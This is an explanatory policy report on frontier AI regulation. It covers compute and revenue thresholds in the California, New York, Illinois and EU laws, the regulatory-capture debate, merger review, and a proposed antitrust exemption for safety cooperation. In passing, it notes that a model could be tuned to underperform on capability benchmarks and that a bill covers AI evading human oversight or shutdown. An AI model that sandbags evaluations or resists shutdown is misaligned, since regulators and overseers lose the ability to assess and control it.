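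China might also respond by combining its own developers, perhaps faster than Western countries could. Bureaucracy could slow a single Western project, and China might try to cut off the project's supply of chips by blockading Taiwan. Pausing a project meant to beat China would also be politically difficult, however large its lead. Forethought thinks these effects could outweigh the benefit of pooling computing power.

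If the United States and China each merged their developers into one project, the race would resemble the two-firm contest that Fudenberg and Koh studied, and they think their results might apply to the two countries. Restraint would then depend on how quickly each side could see what the other had built. Companies reveal much of their progress by selling their models, while a government project could keep its best models secret for years. Unless the two governments let inspectors in, the mergers could make the international race harder to slow.

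## Rules that apply only above a size, and who they favour

Safety laws for frontier AI mostly don't try to change how many developers there are, but lawmakers still have to decide which ones to cover. They usually decide by size, measured in revenue or in the computing power used to train a model. A size threshold can spare a small company costs that would be minor for a large one, but it can also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Some critics think the largest developers support safety rules because smaller rivals will struggle to follow them.

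### The thresholds in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two thresholds. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them, according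 to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

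On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is stricter than California's law in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must register, disclose their main owners and share the cost of the office that supervises them.

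Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same revenue threshold. It is the first US law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act uses a computing threshold, not a revenue threshold, for models with systemic risk. That threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in October, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, as the US think tank Third Way explains.

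The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, but at the recent pace of growth, that gap amounts to only about 20 months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Only a handful of models now exceed the American threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

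Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a House bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that followed in September would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December, and a new Congress takes over in January.

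### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that safety law should cover large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they build. The law might apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They count five to ten companies in the United States that train frontier models.

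One objection to compute thresholds is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Models like this perform better when they have more time to think, which uses compute after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

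Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on its final training run, 3 × 10²⁵ on failed runs and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating training data with another model. The total is 8 × 10²⁵ or 1.3 × 10²⁶, depending on what the law includes, and only the second figure is over the American threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out discarded work would let developers hide much of what they do.

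Automated research makes the counting even harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. It is unclear whether the successor should count. A rule that applies to the company avoids this problem and can also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

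The main objection to company-level thresholds is that small companies can build dangerous models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, used DeepSeek as its example of a developer that such a threshold might miss. It also warned that one could catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending largely solves the second problem but not the first. It also creates accounting problems, because a developer could book a cluster of chips as a cost of serving customers even though its researchers use it at night.

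Another option is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This would cover a cheap but highly capable model, and older models would drop out automatically. But a developer can't know its model's scores before training it, and scores are much harder to check than revenue because the developer could tune the model to do badly on the tests.

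California sets thresholds for both computing and revenue, which may fit the report's advice against relying on training compute alone. But the full duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either one.

### Four hard cases

The spending test in the last column is hypothetical, and the results depend on where a legislature set it.

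| Case | California, and New York from January 2027 | EU | Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low-revenue developer with a highly capable model | Light duties above 10²⁶ operations, none below | Covered above 10²⁵, or if the Commission designates the model | Covered if it spends enough |
| A small AI unit of a giant company | Full duties above 10²⁶, because the parent's revenue counts | Covered above 10²⁵ | Covered if the group's AI spending counts |
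| A group of affiliated firms | The law adds up their revenue, but California may not add up their computing | Covered above 10²⁵, whatever their revenue | Covered if the law adds up their spending |
| A company that modifies an open-weight model | Probably missed unless its own computing exceeds 10²⁶ | Covered if it makes a large enough change to a model above 10²⁵ | Covered only if it spends enough |

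Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like this trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California wouldn't require it to publish a safety framework, because it has no revenue. It also wouldn't have to publish a report until it released the model, which it might never do.

New York's original test would probably have covered the best-funded developers that don't yet have customers. A training run of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $280 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The 2026 amendment therefore removed the safety-framework duty from these developers.

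Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so V3 would fall outside both sets of rules unless the European Commission designated it under the EU's.

Revenue thresholds also react slowly. A developer that made its first sale in January 2027 and earned $5 billion by December would not count as large until 2028.

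When deciding whether a developer is large, California includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. xAI therefore probably didn't need the merger to count as large, since Musk also controlled SpaceX. The computing threshold exempts a bank or carmaker that trains a modest model, however rich the company is, but it also exempts a technology giant's small model that happens to be dangerous.

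**Affiliated firms.** If three sister companies work on the same model in turn, each using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. California counts the original training run plus the changes that "the developer" makes, so the third company could argue that the second company's work doesn't count and the total is only 8 × 10²⁵. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which would make this argument much harder.

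Neither state counts an investor's revenue unless the investor controls the developer. A large technology company could therefore invest billions in a laboratory with no sales, for a 49% stake like the one Meta bought in Scale AI, and the laboratory might still fall below the revenue threshold.

**Modified open-weight models.** An insurer that adds a little training to an open-weight model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is probably not a frontier developer under California law. The law includes the original run in the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use. The Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier supports this reading.

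Under that reading, if one company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company adds another 8 × 10²⁵, neither is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is well over the threshold. In the EU, the second company would become the provider of the modified model.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably falls between the European and American thresholds. Based on Moonshot's published figures, Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If that was 15% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, the total was about 4 × 10²⁵. In California, a developer's safety framework has to cover only its models above 10²⁶, so SpaceX's probably would not have to cover Composer 2.5, regardless of the company's revenue. A law based on the company rather than the model could cover everything SpaceX trains.

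### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules or regulators towards their own interests. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, accused Dario Amodei of seeking it. Miller argued that only wealthy companies could pay for independent testing, and that a start-up with ten employees could not keep up with complex compliance rules. He also argued that limits on open-weight models would push businesses that use them towards paying a company like Anthropic. He compared this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

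David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar accusation on a podcast in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Sacks later warned of long queues of models waiting for approval. Delay could hurt a small developer more than a large one, because a start-up with six months of cash left can't easily wait two months for a test result, while a company with other products on sale can.

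Others object to regulation more generally. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst, told a House subcommittee that the best way to increase competition in AI was to remove old regulatory barriers and avoid adding new ones (Chilson, 2025). The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, argues that differing state laws burden start-ups more than large companies.

The calls to slow frontier development in September 2026 gave critics another reason for suspicion. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that leading developers were under pressure to earn back enormous investments and keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models. A slowdown that also held back open-weight developers would help them do both. Trump refused to slow AI down. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people could work out how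 to scale AI safely, partly by using open models. Palantir is not a start-up, but it builds products on other companies' models and would benefit from a wider choice of them.

Smaller developers had more specific complaints. They were annoyed that the rules of the federal testing framework were unpublished. A company that can't read the rules is at a disadvantage against one whose executives meet the officials who wrote them. Mistral had earlier objected to letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe, and that objection would apply equally to a slowdown designed by the leading developers.

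### Amodei's reply

Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture a month before the September calls, in a post on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic designed its policy proposals to slow the leading developers and give smaller rivals an advantage. He pointed to SB 53's $500 million threshold and to Anthropic's proposal to test frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted to carry out "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about controlling the speed of AI development, by slowing only the very best models and letting developers that were catching up continue.

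This version of a slowdown would shrink the leaders' lead, because a developer six months behind could keep training while Anthropic waited. But the exemption would end when that developer caught up, so Anthropic might lose its lead without falling far behind. Amodei also supported testing open-weight models as they approached the frontier, where they most threaten Anthropic's sales.

A narrower argument for thresholds is that very few companies train frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that each did so only once or twice a year, which would keep the burden of regulation small. It assumed that the computing threshold would rise over time, but California's doesn't rise automatically. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the Legislature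 has to make any change.

### What the laws require and who lobbied for them

Miller's ten-person start-up would have no duties under SB 53 unless it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. At the H100 prices above, that would cost about $140 million, though less on newer chips. Even then, it would not have to publish a safety framework. Illinois requires outside audits only of developers with over $500 million in revenue. None of the three state laws bans open-weight models.

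But Amodei also overstated the exemption when he wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish reports, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. These duties are fairly light today, but they will reach more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the projection of 200 models by 2030 is right, many of those companies will be well behind the frontier.

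Thresholds also do little to help a mid-sized challenger that has just crossed them, because the fixed cost of audits and paperwork takes a much larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's. New York could widen the gap, because its law divides the supervising office's costs "in pro rata shares" without specifying whether developers pay equally or in proportion to their revenue. Regulators could prevent this by charging in proportion to revenue.

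The complaint that state laws conflict is stronger against laws without a size threshold. AI Frontiers cites Colorado and Utah, whose different disclosure rules require separate compliance work. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The public record doesn't support the idea that large developers wrote SB 53 to keep rivals out. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported SB 53, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If strict rules reliably protected the largest developers, these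 three companies should have welcomed SB 1047.

Political spending doesn't divide neatly by company size either. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals don't show what each company asked for, and Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

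There is better evidence that large developers benefit when rules become weaker. New York's amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its latest rate. OpenAI has since endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. It is unclear how much lobbying influenced New York's changes. But a company can capture a regulator by making the rules too weak to constrain it, without driving any start-up out of business.

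Large developers could gain a more direct role in writing the rules through a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Amodei supports Demis Hassabis's proposal for one similar to FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers. Lawfare reported that the administration was considering such a body for AI, and argued that a well-designed governing structure and government supervision could guard against capture. But if the largest developers held most of the board seats, they could require tests they already run, and a new competitor would have to pay for the same tests as soon as it reached the frontier.

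## Merger control and antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation

Competition law affects AI safety in two main ways. Authorities can block a merger between developers, and they can punish separate developers for agreeing to hold back their products, even if the aim is to prevent a disaster. How strictly they should use these powers depends partly on whether one or two companies would end up controlling AI if governments did nothing.

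### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the classic example, because a second line between the same two towns is very expensive and mostly carries passengers the first line could have taken.

Two US law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, think AI may be a natural monopoly. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania argued that training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so a company's average cost falls as it gains customers. Customers also produce data, which can improve the model and attract more customers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman proposed remedies including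 regulating prices and building a public alternative. They want governments to act early, because a company that has already taken over the market could resist more easily.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that followers catch up too cheaply for a monopoly to last. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for a little over $5 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research, but others can now copy the method without redoing that work. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two.

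They also think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so progress depends more on how many good practice problems engineers can build than on how many people use the product.

AI still looks like a natural monopoly under the strict definition. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run, two companies that each train one and split the customers spend $7 billion, while a single company would spend $6 billion. Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that the duplicated $1 billion is small relative to the market. They use similar figures for OpenAI, which expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

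Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the claim that followers catch up quickly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. But some followers catch up by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. A White House official said that Moonshot AI had developed its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If the leading developers found a way to stop distillation, followers would take longer and spend more to catch up, and the leaders' market power would last longer.

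The cost of staying at the frontier has also grown well beyond that of one training run, but Anthropic's recent operating loss is more consistent with fierce competition than with monopoly profits. User data could become important again too. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by guiding people through the work over video. Coding tools may be a more immediate example, since their makers can see which suggestions programmers keep.

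Others see the market differently. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes a market with new entrants and rivalry, not one that has tipped towards a few large firms, while the think tank RAND found that the market for these models has some features of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib also exclude chips and cloud computing from their analysis, and concede that those markets look more concentrated.

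A lasting monopoly in models looks unlikely for now, which is good for customers but less clearly good for safety. If trailing developers need only a few months to catch up, a dangerous capability will soon reach open-weight models. Goldstein and Salib take catastrophic risk seriously but treat it as a separate problem that governments should address with other rules.

### How authorities judge a merger

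US law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the UK and the EU have similar tests. Authorities ask which products customers would switch between, what share of that market the merged company would have, and how easily new competitors could enter. Under their 2023 guidelines, US authorities presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, and leaves it above 1,800. If two of four equal rivals merged, the index would rise from 2,500 to 3,750, so an authority would probably object.

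SpaceX's merger with xAI added almost nothing to the concentration index for AI models, because SpaceX wasn't training a frontier model. A competition authority that looks mainly for overlapping products has little reason to examine such a deal, even though a large parent company in another industry can make a developer much harder to oversee.

Merger authorities treat a fall in quality as harm, just like a rise in price, and safety is part of quality if customers care about it. Suppose two developers compete for hospital customers by publishing their models' error rates. If internal emails showed that they planned to stop publishing after a merger, an authority could use the emails as evidence against the merger. It would have more trouble objecting if the merged company stopped testing whether its models help people make biological weapons, because most of the people at risk aren't its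 customers.

An authority could also object if a developer bought a testing firm and the developer's competitors lost access to the tests. Lawyers would argue that the purchase cut competitors off from something they need, and the case would be strongest if there were few other testers.

Merging companies can cite safety benefits in their defence, but the US guidelines require a claimed benefit to depend on the merger, be verifiable, offset the loss of competition and not come from that loss. A small developer might show that it could protect its model from theft only by joining a company with a secure data centre. Two leading developers couldn't use the main safety argument for a concentrated market, that they would race less after merging, because that benefit would come from ending competition between them.

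A failing developer has another possible defence for a merger if it can show that it would otherwise collapse and that no buyer less harmful to competition exists. The outcome could matter for safety, since a bankrupt developer might sell its model parameters to the highest bidder. But competition law gives an authority no clear reason to prefer the more careful of two buyers.

### What the partnership reviews found

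The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal competition authorities, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to provide information, and its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later.

The staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers' equity and revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partner's cloud. The staff worried that these terms could make it expensive for a developer to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies access to sensitive information about the models. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

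The study covered competition rather than safety, but it shows that competition authorities can compel companies to disclose information, which most AI overseers cannot do. The FTC could require the companies to hand over their contracts, whereas the evaluator METR depends on a developer's permission. But the law generally requires the FTC to keep such documents confidential, so what it learns may not help anyone who oversees safety.

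The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether each AI deal counted as a merger. It blocked none of the five it reviewed.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft didn't gain enough influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | The hire-and-license deal did count as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to matter |
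| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google didn't gain enough influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had strong influence but had not gained control |

The Inflection decision matters most for later deals because it means a hire-and-license deal doesn't automatically escape review in the UK. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review it. The European Commission dropped its own inquiry after the EU's highest court limited which deals national authorities could refer to it.

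US FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review. But even SpaceX's outright purchase of Cursor closed within months.

Critics disagree about whether these authorities have been too cautious or too quick to intervene. The AI Now Institute, in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, calls for tougher scrutiny of partnerships as well as mergers, and for fixed rules that could stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, notes that US, EU and UK authorities were already investigating and considering preemptive action while the market was still young.

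### Why developers hesitate to cooperate

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

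A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but developers can't rely on that.

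The law treats some kinds of cooperation very differently from others. The table follows Felstead's analysis there and in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026).

| What developers do | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| One developer pauses without any agreement | Lawful |
| Several run joint safety tests or share research | Usually the rule of reason, with lower damages if they qualify under a 1984 law on joint research |
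| They share signs of a cyberattack | Exempt under a 2015 law on cybersecurity |
| Each hires the same auditor, who tells them when to pause | Uncertain, because the contracts together may work like an agreement |
| They sign an agreement to pause together | Possibly illegal outright |
| They stop because a statute requires it | Lawful |

Some developers already cooperate on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the White House Accord's six signatories promised similar safety controls without any antitrust exemption. But the steps that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, also make an agreement easier to prove.

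The possible penalties are severe. If three developers delayed a model and a court found that the delay cost customers $200 million, US law would triple the damages to $600 million, and the court could make any one of the three pay the full amount. A developer with even a 5% chance of losing would face an expected cost of up to $30 million. The benefit of a safer model would go mostly to other people, so a cautious lawyer could easily advise against the delay.

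Guidance from the US antitrust authorities once reassured companies that wanted to cooperate, but the authorities withdrew it in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on replacing it. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow if researchers have just found a way to make several companies' models help with an attack.

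The best testimony that the law deters cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Just Security quotes him as saying that members have discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This testimony is useful, but it comes from people who want an exemption. Neither Felstead nor Just Security cites a case in which anyone sued AI developers for cooperating on safety. Just Security also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation, and an exemption wouldn't remove those.

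### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026. Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) led it in the House. The bill would create an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors cooperate in ways competition law might otherwise punish.

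It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
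- unauthorized access to AI that creates one of these dangers or serves one of the four governments.

The list doesn't include fraud or chatbots that harm users' mental health, so developers couldn't rely on the exemption to cooperate against either.

Companies could exchange information, software, hardware, data and staff to address the listed risks. A company that received help would have to use it for security and maintain reasonable internal controls against other uses. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, but would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

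If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. The bill's definition of "exclusive" allows other purposes to account for only an insubstantial part of what they did. Suppose three developers postpone a model that could help design a pathogen, and an executive also writes an email celebrating another two months of sales of the old model. The email wouldn't necessarily defeat their defence, but they would have to persuade a court that sales were only an insubstantial part of the reason for the delay.

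The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if their actions broke antitrust law and were likely to increase the covered risks overall. Under the second condition, a group might lose its protection if it shared details of an attack so carelessly that criminals obtained them.

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as still illegal. In the bill itself, that list limits only the provision on sharing information and assistance, not the one on coordinated delays. A cartel would still fail the bill's exclusive-purpose test, but repeating the list in the delay provision would remove any doubt. The summary also implies that companies must give notice before any coordinated action,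 while the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits.

The notice would do little to improve outside oversight. Companies could start a delay as soon as they had sent the notice, and the bill doesn't limit how long the delay could last. The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order, so antitrust lawyers could apparently read a warning about a dangerous model but not pass it on to the government's AI testers. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to send those testers a copy.

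Google and the advocacy group Encode AI support the bill, according to Schiff's office. So does the Law Reform Institute. The same people wrote its 2025 proposal and Just Security's article, and they think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. Even if it passes, it won't protect developers from European competition law.

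### The objection that the exemption is a ruse

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They instead want a structure for safety talks that could serve until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Hanley and Max von Thun earlier wrote *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), a plan for using competition policy to keep AI open to more companies.

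Other writers share Hanley and Rao's suspicion of the developers' motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Wimbish and Dayen favour using existing laws. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, regards the chief executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection.

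A joint delay could be profitable. If three developers each spend $3 billion a month on training and agree to halve that spending for two months, they save $9 billion in total, and none falls behind the others. The delay could also give safety researchers time they need. The companies' motives matter less if an independent body can check that the danger is real, but the bill does not require such a check before a delay begins.

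US law already offers a more closely supervised way to cooperate. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies can get an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials chair the meetings that draw up an agreement, and competition authorities monitor it. The government used this law in 2020 to coordinate pandemic supplies of medical equipment. This process might suit a planned pause, but it is probably too slow for researchers who need to warn another company the same day. It also depends on an administration willing to sponsor an agreement, and President Trump has refused to slow AI down.

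### Who belongs to the industry's safety bodies

Just Security lists the Frontier Model Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum does not include any start-ups or other small companies, or SpaceX's AI unit. It funds safety research and has run an information-sharing arrangement since March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that few details of how the arrangement works are public.

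The bill would also protect small developers, but it wouldn't require anyone to share information with them. If the forum's members found a new way to remove a model's safeguards and warned only each other, a start-up could release a vulnerable model weeks later. Large developers would then look safer partly because they had kept the warning to themselves. They could also have a good reason to limit who receives it, since each additional recipient might leak it. A neutral body could decide who needs the warning.

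Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

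Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It is unclear how it would enforce them. The White House Accord's signatories may choose their auditors before anyone can certify them, because the accord has a December deadline.

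According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the founders don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, though these developers' models could be covered once they were capable enough. 李 also reports that some people in the industry worry that the standards will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers with no part in writing them. The possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but the group had not approached everyone on its list. If METR's leader helped to set the standards, METR might find it harder to criticize a developer that met them.

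Companies have used safety standards against a competitor before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's widely used code. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that the antitrust laws could apply. A similar vote against open-weight models would be hard to judge, because those models create some real dangers.

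FINRA, the stockbrokers' body that inspired the plan, works under a government regulator that has to approve most of its rules. Without similar supervision, the AI body would be less accountable and have weaker protection from antitrust lawsuits. It could reduce both problems by publishing its votes, giving smaller developers seats on its board and letting companies appeal its decisions to someone outside the industry.

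### Five options compared

Governments could combine some of these options, so the table compares what each would add.

| Option | Likely effect on safety | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Block more mergers | Keeps rivals and testing firms independent, but keeps the rivals racing | Leaves more companies to watch, with simpler lines of responsibility |
| Attach safety conditions to mergers | Could preserve a developer's staff and commitments after a sale | Adds promises that an authority can enforce, if it has the experts |
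| Create narrow exemptions | Makes joint warnings and pauses easier without requiring any | Adds little unless safety officials see the notices |
| Regulate AI like a utility | Could reduce racing, but might slow safer designs too | Gives a regulator strong access to one company, on which the government would also depend |
| Leave the market alone | Relies on customers, reputation and lawsuits | Adds nothing to existing powers |

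Blocking mergers works best where independence is valuable in itself, as with firms that test AI systems, but it is a poor way to slow development. The racing models suggest that a shared limit on speed would reduce the danger far more than adding or removing one developer, and neither blocking nor allowing a merger creates such a limit.

Safety conditions on a merger would restrict what a new owner could change without notice. An authority could have let SpaceX buy Cursor on condition that xAI's safety framework covered Cursor's models and that SpaceX gave six months' notice before weakening it. But competition authorities can normally impose conditions only to remedy a loss of competition, so governments would need a new law or a security review to impose safety conditions. The UK's National Security and Investment Act already covers AI companies, while the main US security review applies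 only to foreign investors.

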